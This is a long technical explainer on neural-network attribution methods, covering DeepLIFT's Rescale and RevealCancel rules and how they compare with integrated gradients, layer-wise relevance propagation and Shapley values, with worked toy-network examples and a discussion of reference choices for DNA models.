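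The problem in the min network is that i₂ cancels part of i₁'s effect on the ReLU, and a single multiplier for the net change cannot show this cancellation. Needing both inputs does not by itself cause the problem. For example, the unit h = max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are 0 or 1, also needs both inputs, but both terms are positive. When a and b go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so Rescale gives a multiplier of ½ and each input correctly gets 0.5.

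### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule to deal with such cases. It splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δz⁺, the sum of all the positive terms, and a negative part Δz⁻, the sum of all the negative ones. It then measures the effect of each part on the output, both with and without the other part, and averages the two results:

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

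Δh⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

In the min network, Δz⁺ = 3 from i₁ and Δz⁻ = −1 from i₂, and the reference value z⁰ is 0. Adding the positive part first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. Adding it after the negative part moves the ReLU's input from −1 to 2 and raises the output from 0 to 2. The average of these two changes is Δh⁺ = 2.5. Adding the negative part first leaves the output at 0, and adding it after the positive part lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the average is Δh⁻ = −0.5. The two averages add up to Δh = 2, as required.

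Each part has its own multiplier, 2.5/3 for the positive part and (−0.5)/(−1) for the negative. The contributions to h are now 2.5 from i₁ and −0.5 from i₂. The output is i₁ − h, so i₁ contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 to it, and i₂ also contributes 0.5. For any positive i₁ and i₂, RevealCancel gives each input half of the smaller value, so the contributions don't jump when the larger input becomes the smaller one.

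If all the terms in a unit have the same sign, one part is zero and RevealCancel gives the same scores as Rescale. This applies to the saturating network and to the threshold example, so RevealCancel solves those problems too. The scores from four methods can be compared on the three small networks:

| Network and input | Gradient × input | Fall in output when one input is set to 0 | Rescale | RevealCancel |
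|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation, i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Threshold, x = 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum, i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Setting inputs to 0 one at a time identifies both inputs of the min network as important, but their scores add up to 2 when the output is 1. In the saturating network, the scores add up to 0. RevealCancel divides the output equally between the inputs in both networks, so its scores cannot distinguish a network that needs both inputs from one that needs only one of them.

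Shrikumar and colleagues point out that RevealCancel's averages are the Shapley values of the two parts of the change. Shapley values are a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory. RevealCancel does not compute them for the separate inputs, because inputs whose terms have the same sign still share their part in proportion to the size of those terms. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) therefore describes Rescale as an approximation with one group of inputs and RevealCancel as an approximation with two. More groups are possible, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with their number.

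The split has to continue through the rest of the network. After the calculation above, the unit h has a difference of 2, made up of a positive part of 2.5 and a negative part of −0.5. The next weighted sum sorts its incoming terms by the sign of the weight times the whole difference. Because h's difference is positive, both of its parts go into the next unit's positive part if the weight is positive, and into the next unit's negative part if the weight is negative.

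This mixing of positive and negative parts matters in deep networks. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses methods that modify the backward pass and finds that for many of them, the product of the layers converges as depth increases, until the scores barely depend on the later layers. The paper attributes DeepLIFT's lack of convergence to its rule for linear layers, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. A variant of DeepLIFT without this mixing did converge.

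### When Rescale is the better choice

RevealCancel can give nonzero scores to inputs that together leave a neuron's output at its reference value. For example, a motif detector might have a bias of −10 and be applied at a position where the matching letters add 11 to its weighted sum and the mismatched letters subtract 4. The ReLU's input is then 11 − 4 − 10 = −3, so the detector's output is 0, the same as in the reference. Rescale gives a multiplier of 0, and none of the letters gets credit from this detector.

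RevealCancel also computes the effect of the positive part alone. Without the mismatches, the ReLU's input and output would both have been 1. Averaging this effect of 1 with the effect of 0 when the mismatches are present gives Δh⁺ = 0.5, and the same calculation for the mismatches gives Δh⁻ = −0.5. The matching letters therefore get positive scores and the mismatched ones negative scores, even though the detector did not fire.

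A detector slides along the whole sequence and does not fire at most positions, so such scores can accumulate. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when an input below the threshold is only noise, because Rescale suppresses it. But an input can also narrowly miss the threshold because a mutation has broken a binding site. The two opposite scores would then show which letters still match and which letter broke the site, while Rescale would give all of them 0. The choice depends on whether the user wants to explain the detector's actual output or find sites that it nearly detected.

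This example also shows why DeepLIFT has a special rule for units with zero difference. The detector's difference from reference is 0, but its positive and negative parts are 0.5 and −0.5. The weight times the difference is 0, so its sign can't determine where to send them. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore send half the weight to the next unit's positive part and half to its negative part. A multiplier of 0 would also satisfy summation-to-delta, but the two parts would then receive no credit from later layers.

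For DNA models, Shrikumar and colleagues use Rescale in the convolutional layers, where units act roughly as motif detectors, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, which combine the detectors' outputs. In their simulation with two planted motifs, this combination produced less noise than using RevealCancel in every layer. It is also the setting for genomics in their software, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*.

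In a test on handwritten digits, DeepLIFT worked better with RevealCancel in every layer than with Rescale in some of them. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they ranked the pixels by their score for 8 minus their score for 3 and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. On 1,000 images, they measured how far this moved the network's log-odds from the original digit towards the target. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved the log-odds further than the other backward-pass methods did, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers reduced the shift.

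Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between the reference and the actual input, did about as well as gradient × input in this test. Shrikumar and colleagues took this to mean that saturation and thresholds cause few problems on these digits. RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from how it handles cancellation. However, erasing a pixel sets it to 0, which is also its reference value, so the test measures something close to what DeepLIFT's contributions are meant to estimate. A method designed to measure sensitivity would therefore be at a disadvantage.

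### Which output to explain

Shrikumar and colleagues compute contributions to the logit rather than the probability because, as described in the first section, contributions to a probability can shrink as the evidence grows. For example, suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs start at 0. If only x₁ rises to 100, the probability rises by 0.5, so under the Rescale rule the sigmoid's multiplier is 0.5/100 = 0.005 and x₁ contributes 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, the probability still rises by 0.5, but the multiplier falls to 0.5/200 = 0.0025 and each input contributes only 0.25.

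The DeepLIFT software computes scores for the logit by default when a network ends in a sigmoid or softmax. A network that predicts a quantity directly, such as a gene's activity level, has no final sigmoid, so the target is its last linear output.

Explaining the logit removes the problem only at the final step. A ReLU deeper in the network can saturate in the same way, as in the example with two redundant inputs, and shrink the scores for the logit too.

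With a softmax, DeepLIFT also subtracts an input's mean contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each class. If an input contributes 4 to the logit of each of three classes, its corrected scores are 0, 0 and 0. If it contributes 5, 2 and −1, the mean is 2 and the corrected scores are 3, 0 and −3. A corrected score measures how much more the input contributes to a class than to the average class.

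Subtracting contributions in this way requires a backward pass for every class. The 2016 paper instead adjusted the weights. For each unit that feeds into the logits, it averaged the unit's weights to all classes and subtracted that mean from each one. This leaves the softmax output unchanged and gives the corrected scores for a class in a single pass.

### Max-pooling

Many convolutional networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each window. A max-pooling unit has several inputs and is not a weighted sum, so neither the Linear rule nor the Rescale rule covers it. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues used the gradient, which is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others, and listed a better rule as an open question. This did not affect their experiments, because the digit network used convolutions with larger steps instead of pooling and the DNA network averaged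 over positions.

The gradient works well if every value in a window is the same in the reference. The largest value in the actual input then has a reference value equal to the reference maximum, so its difference from the reference equals the difference in the output. A reference with the same letter frequencies at every position meets this condition, except possibly near the ends of the sequence, but a reference made by shuffling the letters generally does not.

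Suppose a max-pooling window contains p and q. In the reference, p = 2 and q = 0, so the maximum is 2. In the actual input, p = 0 and q = 5, so the maximum is 5. The output rises by 3, but using the gradient results in contributions of 5 for q, its whole difference, and 0 for p, which breaks summation-to-delta. kundajelab acknowledges that this can happen with nonuniform references, but reports that it has not been a prominent problem in practice.

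The 2016 paper used a different rule, which assigned the output's entire difference to the largest value in the actual input. Here q would get 3, which is the correct total. But the rule fails if that value has not changed. If p falls from 4 to 1 while q stays at 3, the maximum falls from 4 to 3. Because q is now the largest, it would be assigned the difference of −1 even though p caused it, and its multiplier would be −1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

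Captum avoids this by also considering which input is largest in the reference. If the maximum has risen, Captum assigns the difference to the input with the largest actual value. If it has fallen, the difference goes to the input with the largest reference value. In the example with a fall from 4 to 3, p gets −1. Whenever the maximum changes, the chosen input's value must have changed too, so the rule can divide by zero only when there is no difference to distribute.

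Koenen and Wright's R package, innsight, can instead treat a max-pooling layer as average pooling during the backward pass. This spreads credit over the whole window, without having to choose a single value, but it changes the total. With a multiplier of ½ for each value, the contributions in the first example would be −1 and 2.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of 3.

Rules that preserve the same total can still divide it differently. The 2016 paper also included a rule for maxout units, which return the largest of several weighted sums. The rule moves the inputs in a straight line from the reference to their actual values, and weights each slope by the fraction of the line on which it applies. A maximum of p and q is a simple maxout unit, so the rule applies to the window in the first example. There p is larger for the first 2/7 of the line and q for the remaining 5/7. The contributions are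 −4/7 for p and 25/7 for q, which also add up to 3. The paper's max-pooling rule gives 0 for p and 3 for q for the same function and inputs.

### The 2016 version and current software

The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already had summation-to-delta, multipliers, the chain rule and what later became the Rescale rule. It used a single multiplier for each connection and did not separate positive and negative contributions, so it lacked RevealCancel and failed on the min network as described above.

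Much of the available software has the same limitation. Captum's DeepLIFT module supports only Rescale, with RevealCancel planned for a later release, according to its documentation. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, for users of DNA models, likewise presents DeepLIFT as a "rescale" correction to gradients. According to kundajelab, the widely used implementations override the gradient of each operation, and RevealCancel is hard to implement that way. The original DeepLIFT software includes RevealCancel but was tested with versions of Keras and TensorFlow that are now old. Koenen and Wright's innsight offers both rules, with Rescale as the default. It is therefore worth checking which rule produced the DeepLIFT scores in a paper.

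The scores can also depend on how a programmer writes the network. Captum has a separate rule for an explicit minimum operation, which averages over the two orders of changing the inputs. For min(3, 1) with a reference of zeros, this rule gives each input a score of 0.5. If the network computes the same minimum with a subtraction and a ReLU, Captum applies Rescale, which gives the first input 0 and the second 1.

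Captum can also report the gap between the sum of the contributions and the output's difference. A large gap suggests that some operation in the network lacks a suitable rule. A gap of zero is weaker evidence that the rules are suitable, since both answers for the minimum pass the check.

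## How do integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and Shapley values differ from DeepLIFT?

Like DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values compare an input with a reference, and their scores add up to the same total. Layer-wise relevance propagation is closely related to DeepLIFT but has no explicit reference. These methods can give three different sets of scores even for a network with two inputs and one ReLU.

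### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the input's difference from its reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, x⁰ is the reference, and α is the fraction of the line covered. Gradient × input uses only the slope at the end of the line, where the output may have flattened. The average also includes the slopes where the output was still rising. For example, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and slope 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 2, with a reference of 0, the average slope is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full rise in the output.

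The scores add up to F(x) − F(x⁰). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it is the same as DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta. DeepLIFT needs rules that preserve the total at every layer, but for integrated gradients the property follows from calculus. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change.

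In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x⁰ + (k/m)(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total of the scores with the difference in output and adding points if the two disagree.

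### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the output itself instead of a difference from a reference. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one adds to its weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

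In this rule, aᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the layer above, and bⱼ is the bias of unit j. The stabilizer ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Koenen and Wright describe the rule without the stabilizer as the basis of nearly all later variants.

If zⱼ includes the bias and ε goes to zero, basic LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016. Suppose that every unit j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ, where S is the output. This holds at the top, where the relevance is S and the derivative of S with respect to itself is 1. The rule then gives the layer below

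Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂S/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if zⱼ is positive and 0 if it is negative, so it equals the ReLU's slope. By the chain rule, the sum is therefore ∂S/∂aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ. The same argument works for every layer down to the inputs.

Basic LRP therefore has the same faults as gradient × input. In the threshold example, y = max(0, x − 10) at x = 11, the output's relevance is 1 and x receives a relevance of 11/1 × 1 = 11. Leaving the bias out of the denominator would give x a relevance of 11/11 × 1 = 1, but would not fix saturation, because a unit whose value is 0 always receives zero relevance. DeepLIFT avoids both faults by using differences from a reference.

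### Gradients with different slopes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that basic LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both ordinary backward passes, except that they replace the derivative of each nonlinear function with a different slope. Both methods multiply the weights and slopes along each path from an input to the output and add up the products. LRP then multiplies this sum by the input, while DeepLIFT multiplies it by the input's difference from its reference value.

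| Method | Slope used at a nonlinear function f | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| Basic LRP | f(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰) | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ |

LRP's ratio can become very large near z = 0 if f(0) is not 0. At z = 0.01, a sigmoid is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid units, and suspected this ratio was the reason. Rescale's ratio is an average slope between two points, so it never exceeds the function's steepest slope.

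Integrated gradients averages the true slopes along the line from the reference to the input. If a network has only one layer of nonlinear units, followed by a weighted sum, this gives the same scores as Rescale. Each unit's input moves from z⁰ to z at a constant rate along the line, so the unit's average slope is Δh/Δz, the Rescale multiplier. In a deeper network, a path from input to output passes through several nonlinear functions. Integrated gradients averages the product of their slopes, while Rescale multiplies their separate averages, so the scores generally differ.

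Sarpong and Commey list as a known result that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the input increments shrink. Over a short enough step, each ratio of differences that Rescale uses is nearly a derivative.

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on networks for digits, photographs and film reviews. They set random groups of inputs to zero and measured how well the change in output correlated with the group's total score. They found that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results, and they consider DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients. The two differed on a recurrent network whose gates multiply two signals together, an operation the Rescale rule does not cover. All the methods agreed on a very shallow text classifier because it behaved almost linearly.

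### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

The Shapley value of an input is its average effect on the output when the inputs switch from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

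The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i does. Every order starts at the reference and ends at the actual input, so the scores add up to the difference in output between the two.

For d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible sets, or about 10⁶⁰ for 200 letters, so programs have to estimate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP estimates them by evaluating the model on a sample of sets. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that Kernel SHAP would take 300 hours to explain mortality predictions for 137,778 patients.

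DeepLIFT can serve as a much faster approximation of Shapley values. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, point out that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the exact Shapley value at each nonlinear function, and that the approximation comes from how the rule divides this value among the terms of the weighted sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's estimates as biased for a similar reason. It reports that another method, DASP, is less biased but needs at least d evaluations of the model, where d is the number of input features, while DeepLIFT needs a constant number.

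DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. The original version, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used the average input as its only reference. Chen and colleagues proved that the Shapley values for a distribution of references are the average of the Shapley values for each reference. The proof only has to change the order of averaging, because a Shapley value is itself an average of differences in output.

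In a saturating network, averaging the scores from several references can give a different result from using the average reference. For example, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) can be scored at (1, 2) with (0, 0) and (1, 2) as two equally likely references. Against (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives i₁ and i₂ scores of ⅓ and ⅔. Against (1, 2), it gives both inputs 0, so the average scores are ⅙ and ⅓. The average reference is (0.5, 1), where the output is already 1, so using it would give both inputs a score of 0.

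Chen and colleagues also compared a reference of zeros with 1,000 random reference images for a network trained on small photographs. With zeros, as with gradient × input, dark regions got low scores even where they were part of the object. With the random references, relevant dark regions also got credit. The comparison was visual and covered only a few images.

### Three answers for one saturated network

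For the saturating network in the previous section, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give each input 0.5 at (1, 1). They give different results when the inputs are unequal. At (1, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), the output again rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score of i₁ | Score of i₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input and basic LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
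| Setting one input at a time to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |

For Rescale, the ReLU's input falls by 3 and its output falls by 1, so the multiplier is ⅓ and the contributions are 1 × ⅓ = ⅓ and 2 × ⅓ = ⅔. For integrated gradients, the line passes through the points (α, 2α), and the output stops rising when α + 2α reaches 1. The output's slope with respect to each input is therefore 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that, which gives the same two scores. A sum over 10 points gives 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so it needs more points.

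Shapley values give each input ½, because whichever input switches first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other adds nothing, and each input comes first in half of the orders. If i₂ were 20 instead of 2, these scores would stay the same, but Rescale and integrated gradients would give i₁ only 1/21.

Infinitely many pairs of scores for two inputs add up to the same total, so fixing the total doesn't determine the scores. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together, so an input that covers more of the distance to the threshold gets more credit. Shapley values are calculated by switching inputs completely on or off, and the two inputs get equal credit here because either is enough by itself. Suppose i₁ and i₂ are the strengths of a weak and a strong binding site. A biologist interested in how much binding each site provides might prefer the integrated gradients scores of ⅓ and ⅔, while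 one interested in whether each site could activate the gene alone might prefer the Shapley values of ½ and ½.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values by the paths they use. Switching input i₁ and then i₂ follows two sides of a rectangle, and the opposite order follows the other two sides. These paths give scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which Shapley values average. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal. For the minimum of two inputs, it gives all the credit to the smaller one, while Shapley values divide the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

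No pair of scores can match every effect of removing inputs from the saturating network. Both scores would have to be 0 to match the effect of removing either input alone, but they would have to add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied predict the effect of removing every group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

### Two networks that compute the same function

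Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. They argue for implementation invariance, meaning that scores should depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. Training may arrive at either of two sets of weights that represent the same function, and a difference between their scores would not reflect any difference in the model's behavior.

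Their example uses two small networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the two expressions are the same. If x₁ is less than 1, both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1, but Rescale divides the rise differently:

| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
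| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| LRP, biases included | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| LRP, biases left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The contributions are 3 × ½ and −1 × ½. In g, the ReLU that contains x₁ − 1 has a multiplier of ⅔, because its input rises by 3 and its output by 2. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, because its input and output both go from 0 to 1. The contributions are 3 × ⅔ = 2 and −1. On the straight line from the reference, the outer ReLU is active only in the second half, but Rescale does not account for this because it uses only the two endpoints.

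Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say does not hold in general for ratios of finite differences. The rule does hold when each step has only one input and one output, because the intermediate difference cancels out. The problem arises when several changing inputs feed into one unit. If only x₁ differed from its reference, summation-to-delta alone would ensure that Rescale gave x₁ the same score in both networks.

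The objection that LRP violates implementation invariance depends on which LRP rule is used. With biases included and no stabilizer, LRP equals gradient × input in any ReLU network, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. In this example, the scores differ only if the biases are left out. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

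The practical argument for DeepLIFT is that it needs only one backward pass per reference, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues also argue that integrated gradients can be highly misleading, even though it solves the saturation and threshold problems. For the minimum of 3 and 1, integrated gradients gives scores of 0 and 1, as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does, whereas the RevealCancel rule exposes the cancellation and gives each input 0.5.

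RevealCancel also gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both f and g, but it isn't guaranteed to agree for other pairs of networks. Exact Shapley values are implementation invariant and still expose cancellation, since they also give each input of the minimum 0.5. RevealCancel's advantage is that it needs far less computation.

The objection can matter in practice because a programmer can write one function in two ways, even though two trained networks will rarely compute exactly the same function. Captum, for example, gives different scores for an explicit minimum and for the same minimum built from a ReLU. Anyone comparing DeepLIFT scores across software should watch for such cases.

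### Flat stretches and other paths

Integrated gradients includes both the part of the line where the output rises and the part where it is flat. The flat part does no harm in the saturating network, because the slopes there are exactly zero. In a large network, however, individual slopes on a flat part can be far from zero while their effects cancel. For example, if two pixels change by the same amount and have slopes of 5 and −5, the output stays constant but the pixels accumulate large scores of opposite sign.

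Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much this matters for image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020). For each of 2,500 photographs, they found the point on the line where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, and computed separate scores for the stretches before and after it. In the Inception-v3 network, this point came on average 28% of the way along. The remaining 72% accounted for only a tenth of the change in the logit, but the absolute values of its scores added up to about 2.5 times the total for the first stretch. The ratio was about 1.8 for two other networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

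The scores from the flat stretch also seem less informative. Miglani and colleagues erased pixels in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the ranking better separates pixels the model relies on from those it does not. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.28 with scores from the first stretch, 0.25 with ordinary integrated gradients and 0.16 with scores from the flat stretch. The order was the same for the other networks. They therefore suggest plotting the output along the line and, if much of the line is flat, comparing the full scores with those from the rising part.

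Keeping only the rising part shortens the line, but one can also choose a different path γ(α) between the reference and the input. The score then becomes

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂γᵢ · ∂γᵢ/∂α dα

and the total is still F(x) − F(x⁰), whatever the path. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, review several such methods. Guided integrated gradients moves first along the inputs with the smallest derivatives, so that the path picks up less noise. Blur integrated gradients goes from a blurred image to the sharp one. For one-hot DNA, points between two sequences are mixtures of letters, which may contribute to the poor results of integrated gradients in some tests on DNA.

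Zhuo and Ge's own method replaces both the path and the reference. It starts from the actual input and takes an example from another class, such as a handwritten 6 when the input is a 5. It then changes the input step by step so that the values in one of the network's hidden layers become more like those for the 6. These steps form the path, and the last one gives the reference. The path mainly changes pixels that distinguish the two classes for this network, and the output changes quickly along it, so there is less of the path where the output barely changes. But the path depends on a hidden layer, so two networks that compute the same function could give different paths and references. Integrated gradients was meant to avoid this dependence on implementation.

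## What should a sequence be compared with?

A contribution is a share of the difference between the network's output for a sequence and its output for a reference, so it has no meaning until the user chooses the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and expect the answer to depend on knowledge of the field.

The saturating network of the earlier sections, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) with both inputs at 1, shows how much the scores depend on the reference. With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each input 0.5. With a reference of (0, 1), the output is already 1 at the reference, so i₁ gets 0. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. If the inputs are two copies of a motif, the first is based on what the copies produce together, and the second on what one copy adds when the other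 is already there.

### Three references for DNA

The simplest reference has zeros in all four slots at every position, which means no letter at all. Gradient × input implicitly uses this reference. No real sequence looks like this, although some programs encode an unreadable letter as four zeros, including the code in *DeepExplainer Genomics Example*, a demonstration for SHAP, a library that computes Shapley-based scores. Scores against zeros measure the effect of having these letters instead of none, so part of a score may come from having any letter at that position, regardless of which one.

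A second reference uses the average letter frequencies at every position. In their simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues drew A, C, G and T with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and used these as the reference. The scores then measure how the sequence departs from average DNA. This reference works well for a weighted sum in the first layer, because the sum's value on the reference equals its average over random sequences. This no longer holds after a ReLU. A motif detector with a high threshold outputs 0 on the reference, but its average output over random sequences is above 0 because some of them contain the motif by chance.

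The third option is to shuffle the sequence. The usual shuffle preserves the dinucleotide counts, the number of times each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. For example, ACAGA can become AGACA, because both contain AC, CA, AG and GA once each. The tangermeme toolkit shuffles this way by default. According to its tutorial, the shuffle disrupts motifs but preserves the pairs of C and G that cells can methylate, or tag with a small chemical group.

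Comparing a sequence with shuffled copies of itself hides whatever its composition contributes to the prediction. Suppose a network has learned no motifs, and its logit is 0.1 times the number of Gs and Cs. For a 200-letter sequence with 120 Gs and Cs, the logit is 12. Every shuffled copy has the same 120, so its logit is also 12 and the comparison shows no difference.

| Reference | Logit at the reference | Total of the scores | Each G or C | Each A or T |
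|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 12 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Background frequencies | 8 | 4 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average over many shuffled copies | 12 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

The total is 0 when the sequence is compared with its shuffled copies, because each copy has the same 120 Gs and Cs. This helps a biologist who is looking for motifs and wants to ignore composition, but it makes it harder to check whether the network relies on composition, since the only trace is a faint, even pattern of small scores. Shuffling can also miss a repetitive motif, such as GAGAGAGA, because parts of it may survive in the shuffled copies.

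### How many shuffled copies?

A single shuffled copy gives erratic scores, because wherever it has the same letter as the original, the difference from reference is zero and so is the score. tangermeme demonstrates this with a random 2,000-letter sequence that contains two copies of the motif for AP-1, a family of regulatory proteins. With one shuffled reference, several letters inside the second motif score zero. As the number of references rises from 1 to 50, the scores of the two motifs become more alike, and each added reference changes them less.

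By default, tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap* uses 20 shuffled copies, while SHAP's example uses 100. Both average the scores over these references, as DeepSHAP does. When comparing scores for two outputs of the same network, such as the binding of two proteins, one should use the same shuffled copies for both. Otherwise, part of the difference will come from the references.

Another option is to shuffle only part of a sequence, as tangermeme does with a short stretch around the first AP-1 motif. Every letter outside the stretch then gets a score of zero by definition, and the scores inside it describe what the stretch adds to the rest of the sequence. This is like the reference of (0, 1) in the saturating network. If the network needed only one copy of the motif, the scores in the shuffled stretch would add up to about zero.

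There is no agreed way to choose the best reference. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues left open the question of how to compute a good reference from data. The tangermeme tutorial recommends a biologically plausible sequence for which the network predicts no activity, but adds that the best reference is probably unknown, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

### One position under two references

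The effect of the reference is easy to calculate for a single position. Suppose the position holds a G, and the multipliers of its four slots are 1 for A, 2 for C, 4 for G and 1 for T. In a nonlinear network the multipliers depend on the reference, but here we assume they stay the same.

With zeros as the reference, only the G slot differs from its reference value. It goes from 0 to 1, so the G gets a score of 1 × 4 = 4.

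With the background frequencies, all four slots differ:

| Slot | Actual | Reference | Difference | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| G | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| T | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |

The absent letters have contributions too, because the reference contained some of each and the actual sequence does not. To get one score for the position, SHAP's code assigns the sum of the four contributions, 2.2, to the letter present. If it kept only G's contribution, the score would be 3.2, and the scores would no longer add up to the difference in output.

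In general, if rₖ is the reference value of slot k and mₖ is its multiplier, the score of a letter b at this position is

score(b) = m_b − Σ rₖmₖ

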